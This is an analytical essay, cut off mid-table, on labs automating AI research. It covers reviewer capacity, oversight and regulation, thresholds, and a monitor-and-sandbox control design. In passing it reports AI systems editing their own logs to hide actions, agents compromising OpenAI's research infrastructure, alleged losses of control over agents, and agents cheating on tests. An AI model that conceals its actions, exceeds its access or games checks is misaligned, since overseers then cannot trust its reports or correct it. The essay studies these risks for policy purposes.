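In *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, published on 8 September, the journalist Kelsey Piper (2026) argued that OpenAI and Anthropic intend to hand as much research as they can to AI. She said this necessarily reduces human oversight, because the companies want to run more agents than people have the attention to monitor. Researchers would end up reading AI-written reports about the next generation of models, and each new model would make the reports arrive faster. Eventually a researcher might read that two years of work had taken two weeks, and would have to trust the AI that wrote the report.

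Piper pointed to where the companies spend their resources. OpenAI had reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents internally rose 100-fold in six months. She believes the public does not know about these plans and would try to stop them if it did. She proposes regulation and has also suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Mowshowitz backed a subpoena on 9 November so that Congress could see METR's full report.

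She is right about the direction, but her dates are too early. She called this the plan for "next spring", although the target she quotes from OpenAI for an automated AI researcher is March 2028. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published two days before her essay, also describes that researcher as working under human supervision. People at OpenAI still set priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what OpenAI's coding agents wrote.

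A detail in that same report supports Piper's argument. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours to help researchers with failing experiments. Attendance fell in 2026 as agents took over the troubleshooting, and one team stopped holding the sessions. This is probably good for productivity, but it also removes a place where people learned what was going wrong in each other's work, without anyone having to decide to reduce oversight.

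### A reviewer with a fixed number of hours

Piper's point about attention is easy to put into numbers. As an illustration, suppose that one reviewer can properly check 10 pieces of agent work in an eight-hour day, and that the agents now produce exactly 10. For the growth rate, take the figure from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the November follow-up to the September report. As Ginns and colleagues relate, OpenAI said that agent workdays per researcher had risen elevenfold over five months. The monthly growth factor is

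11^(1/5) ≈ 1.62

so the work doubles about every six weeks. If it keeps growing at that rate and the reviewer's capacity stays fixed, the reviewer soon falls behind.

| Months from the start | Pieces of work per day | Share the reviewer can check properly | Time per piece if the reviewer looks at all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100% | 48 minutes |
| 1 | 16 | 62% | 30 minutes |
| 3 | 42 | 24% | 11 minutes |
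| 5 | 110 | 9% | 4 minutes |
| 10 | 1,210 | 0.8% | 24 seconds |

Better tools help less than one might hope. Software that doubled the reviewer's speed would gain six weeks, and a tenfold increase would gain less than five months.

The illustration probably exaggerates how fast the need for review grows, because an agent workday measures running time. In its September report, OpenAI put agent work at 3.1 workdays for every human workday in mid-August, up from less than one before June. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explained that this means 24.8 hours of agents running for each eight-hour human day, much of it in parallel, though Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, described it as more than three days of "research output". Agents may spend many of the 24.8 hours on failed attempts, which a reviewer never needs to see.

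The steep growth appears in more than one measure. OpenAI's *how agents are transforming work* reported that median use in the research department was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025, or about 78% growth a month. Willison (2026) highlighted another OpenAI chart, which shows the median researcher's daily spending on agents rising from about $50 in April to about $600 in late August. Most of that rise came after late July, and Willison's best guess was that staff had just gained access to a stronger model. If so, reviewers should expect sudden jumps in the amount of work they receive rather than steady growth.

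Narayanan's answer would be that a reviewer should not try to keep up with every task. Random checks can do a lot. In the fifth month of the illustration, a reviewer who picks 10 of the 110 pieces at random has a 9% chance of seeing any particular one. If the same fault turns up in 25 pieces over several such days, the chance of seeing at least one of them is

1 − (1 − 10/110)^25 ≈ 91%

This works for repeated behavior, such as an agent regularly cheating on its tests, but a single harmful change still gets through 91% of the time. So a company needs a way to identify the few steps where one mistake could do great damage, and to require a person to decide on each one.

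Evidence about where agents fail can also help reviewers decide what to check. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*, reported OpenAI's November results, in which agents succeeded on 79% of tasks monitoring training runs but failed on 75% of complex tasks writing inference code, which runs a finished model. A sensible reviewer would spend more time on the inference code. The high monitoring score is not entirely reassuring, because it gives companies a reason to let AI do the monitoring as well.

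### What survives if a person only approves summaries

Piper fears that reviewers will stop checking the work itself and instead approve a daily summary written by AI. How much would be lost depends on what the reviewer was there to do, and the essays don't distinguish between catching errors, having someone to hold accountable, and keeping the power to change course.

Relying on summaries makes catching errors harder than any other part of the reviewer's job. A reader can notice that a summary contradicts itself or promises too much, but an agent that has misunderstood an experiment will unknowingly describe it wrongly, and one that is hiding something will leave it out. Piper noted that today's AI systems sometimes edit their own logs to conceal what they did, even if nobody asked them to. Reviewers therefore need access to the raw records and time to open some of them without warning.

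Even summaries by people can mislead. The public version of Anthropic's August risk report expressed more confidence that the speed-up was less than twofold than the private version did. Brinsa thought this difference mattered more than the speed-up itself. METR found the difference only because it could read both versions.

Formal accountability remains, because each approval still has a person's name on it and a company or a court can ask that person to explain it. But the person can truthfully answer that the summary looked fine. Blaming someone for a fault they had no means of finding does little to prevent the next one. Accountability works better if approvers may refuse to sign until they have seen the evidence, and if their employer gives them time to review it.

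The power to change course holds up best, because a person can stop a project without understanding it. OpenAI did something like this on 20 July 2026, when it temporarily shut down the service that ran its training environments after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI acted because it had found out about the breach. A reviewer who sees only a reassuring summary could also stop a project, but would have no reason to.

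Steering research also takes more knowledge than stopping it. On 7 August, OpenAI placed further restrictions on Astra, its newest model, because of its possible cyberattack capabilities. Over the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Use for other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop. The restriction worked as intended for Astra, but overall research use hardly fell. A person who approves only one project's summary would not see where the effort had gone.

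A person who only approves summaries is a weak emergency brake, though still worth having. This role falls well short of the human control Narayanan has in mind, which includes investing in people's understanding of the work. It also gives little support to Salvaggio's case, because someone who sees only the agents' own account of their progress would have difficulty noticing that they have run out of ideas.

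### What human decisions cost

Human review slows research down and, as Amdahl's law implies, takes up a growing share of the time as AI gets faster. Narayanan accepts the delay because the bottleneck keeps people in control. Salvaggio argues instead that a loop without redirection would waste its speed. OpenAI's data currently give his view some support, since over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. Taking people out today would therefore remove the delay but also lose some of the successes.

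That support will shrink as agents improve, and delay has its own drawbacks. OpenAI argues that an automated AI researcher could also work on safety and build defences against dangerous AI. A rule that slows all research slows this work too. How much depends on which decisions need a person's approval. If a person must approve each large training run, the agents lose little time, whereas requiring approval for every small experiment would leave most of them waiting.

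Many reviewers would also come to approve whatever reaches them, because they have 24 seconds per item or because saying no is awkward. Narayanan's condition that people invest in understanding only partly answers this problem, since he does not say how many points of oversight are enough. A company could test whether its reviewers are really making decisions by inserting known faults and counting how many they catch.

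The hardest objection is that a careful company that keeps people in the loop may fall behind a rival that does not, and the research then goes ahead under the less careful company. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026), published the day after METR's assessment, uses game theory to analyse whether to start recursive self-improvement when another party faces the same choice. Conitzer also argues that the field lacks clear frameworks even for thinking about the likely outcomes.

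An invented example shows why the rival's choice matters so much. Suppose each of two companies would lose 100 units in a catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if one company closes its loop and 15% if both do. A company that closes its loop alone gains a lead worth 7 units, and the other loses 7.

If the rival keeps people in the loop, closing the loop gains 7 but adds an expected cost of 10, so a company that can count on its rival's restraint should hold back. If the rival has already closed its loop, following it adds an expected cost of only 5 and wipes out a loss of 7, so the company should follow. In general, with *b* for the value of the lead, *L* for the cost of catastrophe, and *q*₁ and *q*₂ for its probability when one or both companies close their loops, both restraint and a race are stable when

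(*q*₂ − *q*₁)*L* < *b* < *q*₁*L*

In that range, a believable assurance that its rival would keep its loop open would be enough for a company to do the same, but its own good intentions would not. If the lead were worth more than 10 in the example, each company would close its loop whatever the other did, and only an outside rule or penalty could stop them.

This is a good reason to treat human decision points as a matter for regulation, as Narayanan and Piper both do, and not only as good practice within a company. A common rule would remove the advantage of dropping human decisions if someone could check compliance. OpenAI has said the law should require OpenAI and other companies to publicly track their progress toward RSI. That would help rivals judge each other's pace, but they would also need to know whether people were still making the decisions.

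## Rachel Steratore's call to prepare, and what the US government has in place

A shared rule about human decisions in AI research only works if a government can see inside the companies and act on what it finds. *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?*, an episode of the radio programme Marketplace Tech from 24 November 2026, started from METR's assessment and asked whether government can keep up. The guest was Rachel Steratore, a senior researcher at RAND, a nonprofit research organisation that has long advised the US government. She studies technology together with the people and institutions around it. According to the programme's summary, she advises preparing now for increasingly advanced AI.

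Marketplace introduced RSI as AI that "sort of builds itself", leading to a rapid explosion in capabilities. This combines full automation and an explosion, two things that Davidson treated separately. The *Technical primer* that the AI Security Institute, a British government body, published on 30 November uses Anthropic's narrower definition, full automation with no human intervention. The narrower definition is more useful for planning, because a government would want to know that people were no longer in the loop whether or not an explosion followed.

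### What there is to prepare

Marketplace referred listeners to a RAND paper, *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*. Another RAND paper, on how the US can keep its advantage on the way to superintelligence, sets out large-scale preparations. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarised its main idea, a strategy called "Freedom of Action", under which the government should spend money now to keep its options open because nobody knows how the next phase of AI will go.

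Some items on RAND's list are very broad, such as raising AI literacy and overhauling the national security agencies. Others bear directly on AI research. RAND wants tools for monitoring what the most advanced systems in the US and abroad can do, and the compute behind them. It also wants technology for verifying international agreements, officials with the expertise to regulate AI, and "break-glass" plans for a crisis.

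Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) made 23 recommendations in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, a paper from the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington. They call the recommendations "low-regret", meaning roughly that they would be worth having even if forecasts that automation will come soon are wrong. The paper was a response to a July letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI R&D through international coordination. The employees claimed that their companies were close to fully automating the work and that this would bring serious risks. The paper's last recommendation is for countries with national AI institutes to work together on guidelines for managing these risks and on the technical means of verification.

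To enforce any rule about keeping people in the loop, the government would need four of these preparations: information from inside the companies, staff who understand it, legal authority to act, and a plan for an emergency. The United States has part of each.

### Information from inside the companies

According to Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, information comes first because much of the best evidence about automated R&D stays inside companies, and automation could speed up progress with little warning, which could leave the government and the public unprepared. The post calls for companies to disclose more about how much of their R&D they have automated, what policies they use to manage the risks, and what has gone wrong. As late as October, Perrigo (2026), in *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race*, described a report on how companies pursue self-improving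 AI as a rare look inside.

The White House has tried to address this through voluntary commitments from companies. On 29 September, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that the administration now uses "Super Intelligence" for all AI, so the accord is less specifically about superintelligence than its title suggests. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), the White House said on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

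How much the auditors learn will depend on those standards. If the standards require a company to record who approved each change to a model and when, an auditor could find a closed loop by reading the records. An auditor who only checks that a safety team exists and meets regularly could pass a company in which agents do everything. The order of the deadlines is also awkward, because companies must hire their auditors a month before the standards are due.

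The auditors' independence also matters. METR took no payment from Anthropic, yet Salvaggio still described it as having close ties to the industry it monitors. An auditor that a company chooses and pays has even closer ties. The accord would be more useful to outsiders if auditors also reported to the government, which could then compare what the six companies told their six auditors.

The other source of information is access to models before release. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" under which the government could examine top AI models up to 30 days before they come out. This gives officials the chance to test a new model themselves, which METR did not have.

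But under the 30-day test, the government would see each model only a month before customers do. By then, most models would already have been doing research inside the company for some time, and models that are never released wouldn't be tested at all. METR needed Anthropic's internal models and the dates when staff first got them to see that the pace had changed. If two companies released equally capable models on the same day, and one had used its model for six months to build the next one, the 30-day test could give both the same result.

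The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that, as of early November, officials would not disclose details of the arrangement. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether officials ask about automated research at all. Anthropic had at least given a reason for its redactions that readers could judge.

### People who can read the evidence

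In 2025 the Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, whose work includes testing models under voluntary agreements with developers. The government therefore already has some capacity to test models. Whether it has enough staff depends on the workload, and METR's work gives a rough idea of how large that would be.

METR spent 28 person-weeks on Anthropic over about eleven weeks. To do the same amount of work in a 30-day window, or about 4.3 weeks, the government would need

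28 ÷ 4.3 ≈ 6.5

people working full time on one company, and about 39 if all six companies in the accord released models in the same month. That covers only the kind of work METR did. Hands-on tests of a model for dangerous abilities would come on top. The number is small for a federal agency, but these people would need to know AI research well enough to notice when a company's account of it is wrong, and the companies they inspect would be competing to hire them.

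The workload will probably grow. The AI Security Institute warned that faster progress could outpace the ability to measure what models can do, assess their risks, and develop and test safeguards. An agency that hires for the present pace would therefore fall behind, like the reviewer with a fixed number of hours. More frequent releases would also make the agency's 30-day windows overlap.

### Authority to act

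The government has already shown that it can force a company to withdraw a model. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, the rules on which technologies may go to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI later limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The June executive order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argued that the government has a licensing system in practice.

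This answers part of Marketplace's question, since it shows that officials can act within days if they want to. In June, however, they took models away from customers. Unless such an order also covers internal use, the company can keep using its model to write code and run experiments, so the order wouldn't prevent a closed loop.

Members of Congress have made three major proposals to give the government more regular powers. None was law as of 4 December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), published by the AI policy publication Transformer, compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. They differ in where the government would step in.

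Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would let the regulator evaluate a model and block it, but would set no binding federal safety standards. This makes the bill less likely to lock in a bad rule, and also means it includes no general duty to keep people in the loop.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a company to get an official's approval before releasing an advanced model, which would give a human the final decision on release. But by the time a company asks for approval, the model may have done months of work on its successor. If the law applies only to release, it could even give a company a reason to keep its best model for internal research, which would need no approval.

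The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, reaches furthest into AI companies. It would place government evaluators inside them, much as Anthropic gave METR's staff desks and equipment, but with legal authority. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Of these three measures, the evaluators are best suited to finding a closed loop because they would be present while the research happens. Liability helps less. It gives companies a reason to be careful with agents that can reach outside systems, but a company that has lost track of its own research owes no damages until someone is hurt.

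### Plans for an emergency

Suppose an evaluator reports that a company's agents have been training and adopting new models for two weeks and that nobody there can explain the latest one. Someone would have to decide whether to stop the work, which computers to shut off, whom to tell, and what evidence to require before restarting it. RAND has used games to study how officials and experts might handle broadly similar situations.

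In one 2025 series, players responded to the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI about as capable as people at most mental work. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) reported in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* that players' advice depended on how much time they thought the government had, which depended on what they took AGI to be. Those who thought it would give a lasting advantage to whoever got it first wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures.

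Definitions are worth settling before a crisis, because two officials who agree on every fact could still give opposite advice if one thinks a closed loop means superintelligence by next month and the other thinks it means faster software development. A plan is also worth writing early, even if nobody follows it exactly. Officials who think they have no time will skip the steps that normally catch mistakes, unless someone has already worked out which ones they can safely skip.

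A newer series of games dealt with economic disruption. Sytsma (2026), in *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios*, drew together 26 games in which players named the capabilities and playbooks they would want before a period when social legitimacy, economic stability and technical control might all collapse. Such games show what informed people think they would need, which is weaker evidence than observing what a real crisis requires. Still, they suggest an emergency plan for AI research would have to involve more than one department, because the same event could affect both the labour market and the security services.

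The United States has no public plan of this sort for AI research. The withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June seems to have been improvised, using a law written for another purpose. When the Institute for Security and Technology announced a project on governing self-improving AI, with an initial grant of $875,000, it noted that nobody has agreed on which signs of self-improvement should lead to closer monitoring, coordinated action or a pause. Without that agreement, even an official with full authority and a good evaluator would have to decide at the time whether the situation was an emergency.

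### Whether the measures start in time

The measures start at very different times.

| Measure | Status on 4 December 2026 | When it starts |
|---|---|---|
| Government access before release | Voluntary; details secret | Already in use |
| Accord: safety teams and outside auditors | Voluntary | By 31 December 2026 |
| Accord: minimum standards for internal controls | Voluntary | By 31 January 2027 |
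| FRONTIER Act and MONITOR Act | Proposed | No earlier than the day they become law |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | 18 months later for most measures |

The proposals in Congress have less time than the table suggests, because any bill that has not become law lapses when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Unless one of the three passes within a month, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, which will have new members. If the SAFE AI Act became law on the first day of that Congress, most of its measures would start in July 2028.

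If the short forecasts are right, AI could take over the research before the evaluators arrive. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reports that some experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as next year, and the AI Futures Project's estimates for a superhuman AI researcher range from February 2027 to mid-2028. If Erdil's median forecast of 2040 for full automation is right, the evaluators would have more than a decade to spare.

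Eighteen months also allows for more progress when the pace is speeding up. Starting from twice the old pace, the earlier formula gives 3 years' worth of progress at the old pace if the speed stays constant, 5.3 years' worth if it doubles every year, and 10.1 years' worth if it doubles every six months. Congress would be writing rules for models several generations beyond the ones its members had seen.

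The accord is the only new measure that starts soon enough if the short forecasts are right, and it depends on companies keeping a promise. A company that falls behind a rival, or thinks it is about to win, would have much to gain by letting its safety team's approvals become a formality, and the accord gives no one the legal power to stop it.

The Center for American Progress's *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* proposes a temporary committee with members from both the House and the Senate. The think tank, which is close to the Democratic Party, considers the threat from automated AI R&D serious and urgent enough for Congress to act decisively. AI touches the work of many standing committees, and a joint committee would put one group of members in charge of it. Such a committee usually investigates and recommends, so both chambers would still have to pass any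 law. But if they gave it subpoena power, it could immediately ask for METR's full report, as Mowshowitz wanted, and get some of the information that the other preparations most lack.

### The case for waiting

One argument against acting now is that the evidence is too uncertain. CSET reported that some experts at a July 2025 workshop saw AI's growing role in research as a sign that full automation was coming, while others saw it as a mundane extension of existing software tools. METR's assessment has weakened the second view but does not rule it out, because METR was substantially uncertain about its guess that AI caused most of the speed-up. The AI Security Institute also stresses that nobody knows how far or how fast the automation will go, and that progress could slow.

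Uncertainty about whether an intelligence explosion will happen is a good reason to avoid drastic measures, but a poor reason to avoid modest ones. Erdil, one of the more sceptical forecasters, still gave about a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion before 2029. At those odds, a preparation that would certainly prevent some loss from an explosion is worth up to a fifth of that loss, and one that works half the time is worth up to a tenth. Forty skilled inspectors would easily be worth it, but a rule that held back every American company for years might not be. GovAI thinks heads of government urgently need to understand and prepare for an intelligence explosion, but it also expects one to bring forward AI's benefits dramatically. Delaying those benefits without preventing any harm would be a real loss.

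Early rules may also fit the wrong technology. A law that names particular benchmarks would soon be out of date, because models already get top scores on many of them. Rules that apply when a model is released already miss much of what matters, although they made sense when the main danger came from what customers might do with a model. Congress can reduce this problem by letting a regulator choose the tests, as all three proposals do in some form. That wouldn't solve it entirely, because the law would still have to define what the regulator may examine. A regulator given authority over "releases" in 2027 could be unable to examine the important models if companies kept them internal.

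The last argument is that government would rely on what companies choose to disclose. For example, rules based on the public version of Anthropic's August risk report would have rested on a firmer conclusion than the company held in private.

This is a strong argument against writing detailed rules today, but it doesn't justify waiting, because the companies already have the missing evidence and won't share it until someone can demand it. Well before any decision about limits, a law could require companies to report on automated research and allow inspectors to check the reports.

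Powers to block models are harder to defend as a low-regret step. A government can misuse them, for instance to favour one developer over another, and the secrecy around the June framework makes such misuse hard to detect. An official who withdraws a model should therefore have to publish the reasons, or at least give them in confidence to a court or a congressional committee.

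## Thresholds for deciding when AI research needs stronger human control

A threshold specifies in advance when a regulator should use its inspectors and its power to block models. Setting one requires a sign that people are leaving the loop, a way to measure it, a level, and a duty that applies once that level is crossed. In Anthropic's policy, the sign is faster progress, measured by comparing today's pace with the pace before AI contributed much, and the level is double the earlier pace.

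A threshold based on research speed can fail in three ways. Research can speed up because a company hired well, so a company may cross the threshold while people still make every decision. The measurement may be too rough to distinguish a 1.8-times speedup from a 2.2-times speedup. And crossing the threshold has no effect unless it triggers a duty, such as letting inspectors in within a month.

### Telling routine development from self-improvement

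Krystal Jackson directs AI security research at the Institute for Security and Technology. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, she asks how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement, and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. The subtitle mentions both risk thresholds and "safety guarantees".

It makes sense to ask about configurations, or how a model is used, rather than models. Claude suggesting code to an engineer is routine. If the same Claude writes the code, runs the experiment, grades the result and merges the change, the loop is closed, although the model is no more capable. A threshold based only on what a model can do would treat the two cases alike. Jackson's post opens a series from the Institute for Security and Technology's project on self-improving AI, which is drafting guidance with developers and researchers. The project's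 page, *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, reports broad agreement that such systems need a new kind of oversight, but "no consensus on what that should look like".

A detailed proposal came from China in July. Huxiu's *当AI开始自己造自己* ("When AI starts building itself", 2026), an essay the business site republished from the newspaper *Economic Observer*, criticises OpenAI's and Anthropic's proposals for starting from a model's abilities and the risk of catastrophe instead of examining the loop's parts. It proposes five levels as an alternative.

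| Level | What AI does | Duty on the developer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives ordinary help with research | None |
| 2 | Optimises towards a fixed goal | Run it in isolation and keep logs |
| 3 | Forms its own hypotheses and changes the system's structure | Limit its resources and permissions, and submit to outside tests |
| 4 | Does most of the research process | Get a special licence and accept continuous audit |
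| 5 | Improves itself fully | No unsupervised development; international evaluation of every experiment |

The essay adds four "gates". The first limits the changes AI may make by itself, and the second controls its access to key resources. The third divides the steps of research so that no system both proposes a change and judges it. The fourth requires people to approve every major change before it takes effect.

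Anthropic would probably be at level 3. Its contest to speed up training code has a fixed goal, which puts it at level 2, but in its safety trial the agents designed every experiment themselves. AI does not yet do most of the research, so level 4 seems too high. At level 3 the company would have to submit to outside tests, and METR's assessment would not qualify because METR did not test the unreleased models. It is unclear whether the levels apply to a project or to a whole company, which matters when one team works at level 2 and another at level 4.

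### Three triggers applied to Anthropic

A law could also use a single trigger, such as the speed of progress, the share of work done by AI, or the absence of human decisions. The table applies all three to METR's and Anthropic's figures. The threshold of two for speed comes from Anthropic's policy, while the threshold of half for AI's share of the work is invented for the comparison.

| Trigger | Figure for Anthropic | Crossed? |
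|---|---|---|
| Speed: central estimate of 2 or more | 1.9 | No |
| Speed: the same, with all developers' models in the analysis | 1.4 | No |
| Speed: 2 lies within the 95% interval | 1.5 to 2.8 | Yes |
| Share: AI writes over half of merged code | More than 80% (May) | Yes |
| Share: AI leads over half of R&D work | 26% (August) | No |
| Absence: no human decision anywhere in the cycle | People still set directions and judge results | No |

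On speed, both central estimates are below 2, but the interval around 1.9 includes it. Whether Anthropic meets the threshold therefore depends on how sure a regulator has to be. If the interval is treated as a probability distribution, and errors above the central estimate are assumed to follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that the true figure exceeds 2 is roughly 40%. A rule that required a doubling to be more likely than not would therefore not cover Anthropic, but it would be covered by a rule that applied unless the company could show the figure was below 2.

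A rule based only on the slope of the curve would miss a sudden jump, which may be more dangerous than a rise in slope because it leaves less time to react. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the LessWrong user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that a jump with Claude Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, also fit the data quite well. If that is right, Anthropic is below the threshold even though its models are just as good.

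A trigger based on AI's share of the work depends on which work counts. Anthropic is far over the threshold if a regulator counts lines of code, but well under it if the regulator counts AI-led research. People could also do very little of the work and still make every important decision. *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* (Scribner, 2026) reports that an OpenAI employee described the training of new experimental models there as largely automated, with AI running experiments "as directed by humans". OpenAI would cross most share thresholds on that description, but humans would still be directing the experiments.

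The trigger closest to Narayanan's proposal is the absence of human decisions. Checking for this requires approval records but no baseline or statistics. A company can still have people choose the year's goals while smaller loops run for weeks without them. The rule also has to apply before the company removes people from the decision, because afterward the people who could carry it out will already have left the process.

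Speed is still worth measuring because records can be false. If a company records human approval of every change but its research pace triples, an inspector has reason to ask how the reviewers keep up.

### Late detection

METR published its assessment twelve weeks after it started work at Anthropic. If the pace of progress doubles every six months, it rises by another 38% in that time. A regulator who wants safeguards working by a certain point has to set the trigger lower:

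trigger level = level at which safeguards must be working ÷ 2^(delay ÷ doubling time)

If the pace of research doubles every six months and safeguards are ready three months after they are triggered, safeguards needed at a pace of 2 must be triggered at about 1.4, which is METR's lower estimate. If the delay is six months, the trigger falls to 1, so work on the safeguards must start before there is any acceleration to detect.

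A short delay is hard to achieve because the data are noisy. dprkay reads METR's graph as showing that Anthropic's index now rises by 29 points a year, compared with about 15 at the old pace. The speed-up adds a little over one point a month. Two unreleased models in the data share dates with public ones, and dprkay takes each pair to be versions of the same underlying model. The scores within each pair differ by 1.6 to 1.7 points. The extra progress from a near-doubling takes about six weeks to exceed that difference, and a regulator would want more than one such reading.

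The tests are also becoming too easy for the most capable models. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes about half the time. METR measures length by timing skilled people on the same tasks. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The set contained few very long tasks, and the model solved nearly all the others.

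On 20 November Kinniment and colleagues updated the measure, adding tasks that would take people far longer and open-ended tasks whose answers no program can check. They concluded that the capabilities most relevant to AI R&D were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, gives a doubling time of four months for the earlier version of the chart. At that rate, the two ends of Cotra's interval are more than 14 months apart.

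Some of the new tasks call for judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results.

These results make it harder to base a threshold on a single measure. Time horizons on checkable tasks keep growing exponentially, so a threshold based on them could lead people to conclude that AI is ready to replace researchers who still do something it can't. Models score zero on designing useful evaluations, so a threshold based on that task would give no warning until the score rises, and by then models may be improving at it very quickly.

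METR's estimate of how fast time horizons grow seems more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data with the uncertainty in the human completion times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so with a four-month doubling time, models could cross a fixed threshold almost five months earlier or later than estimated. The doubling time might still be wrong if METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, and ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check this.

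*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analyzes results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and finds that tasks that take people 2 minutes are hardly easier for AI than tasks that take 30. Raising a system's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is thus much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. A constant doubling time can therefore hide uneven progress in ability. This is less of a problem for today's models, which are well past that range, but METR's new, longer tasks could contain another range where difficulty barely rises with length.

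In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) doubts that any of these charts describe real research and concludes that the forecasts are badly wrong. He compared time horizons estimated from benchmark scores with data from inside companies. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. This gap is a reason to base thresholds on data from real work, although that means relying on records that companies keep themselves.

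### OpenAI rates its own model "High"

On 17 November OpenAI released two models, GPT-6.2 Astra for the hardest projects and the more efficient GPT-6.2 Sol for everyday work. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), the company rated Astra "High" for AI self-improvement and Sol below that level. Way Into AI's *What mattered · week 47* (2026) described Astra as the first released model to be rated "High" in this category.

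OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) treats self-improvement as one of three tracked categories, alongside cybersecurity and biological and chemical capabilities. For self-improvement, it has a section on evaluations for the "High" level but none for "Critical", the level above, which it does cover for the other two categories. In the April 2025 version of the framework behind these ratings, "High" meant a model was roughly as helpful as a capable mid-career research engineer assisting each OpenAI researcher, and "Critical" meant it could fully automate AI research.

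The rating measures what Astra can do, not how many decisions OpenAI leaves to it. A company could involve a person at every step when using a "High" model, or use a weaker model with no human involvement. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published the next day, describes how the company handles its models internally, with sandboxes during research, then alignment tests and close monitoring once staff use a model.

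OpenAI chose the evaluations, ran them and decided the rating. It rated Astra "High" rather than placing it just under the threshold, which is evidence that companies don't always choose the lower rating. But the rating did not stop the launch, so OpenAI had little reason to avoid it. A company would be under much more pressure to give a lower rating if a high one meant months of delay. Anthropic's disagreement with METR over the August risk report shows how much room for judgement a company has when its figures are close to a threshold.

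A threshold based on reported incidents relies on companies to disclose them, and OpenAI's disclosures are in dispute. According to Way Into AI, California's attorney general sued the company in November and says it admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times in testing but publicly reported only 27 cases. No court has tested the claim yet. If it is right, the threshold would have counted only about a third of the incidents. Governor Newsom proposed a cap on self-improving AI two days after the suit, and the state would have to decide whose incident counts to use for it.

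Companies also use different measures. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses OpenAI's own version of the Epoch index, while Anthropic uses its AECI. Two companies that each report a doubling on a private index may have sped up by different amounts.

The usual reply is to propose outside audits. Lorica asked what meaningful independent evaluation would require. Redactions like those in METR's assessment would matter less if an auditor reported in full to a regulator, which the coming standards under the White House Accord could require. But an auditor who visits once or twice a year would face at least as long a delay as METR did.

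### Checking every action instead of waiting for a threshold

On 7 December, Ginns and colleagues proposed a design for building oversight into the research process. They argue that safety rules in nuclear power, aviation and finance depend on people being able to understand the work, keep up with it and hold someone to account, and that recursive self-improvement (RSI) undermines all three. The table lists the main parts of their design.

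| Measure | Who applies it | What happens when a check fails |
|---|---|---|
| A sandbox with one gateway to the outside | Ordinary software, not an AI model | The gateway blocks any operation without prior approval and can stop a run |
| Risk tiers for expected actions | Human researchers, before each project | Actions that are hard to reverse wait until people approve a written case |
| First monitor, which checks every action in advance | A model from the same developer | It freezes the run |
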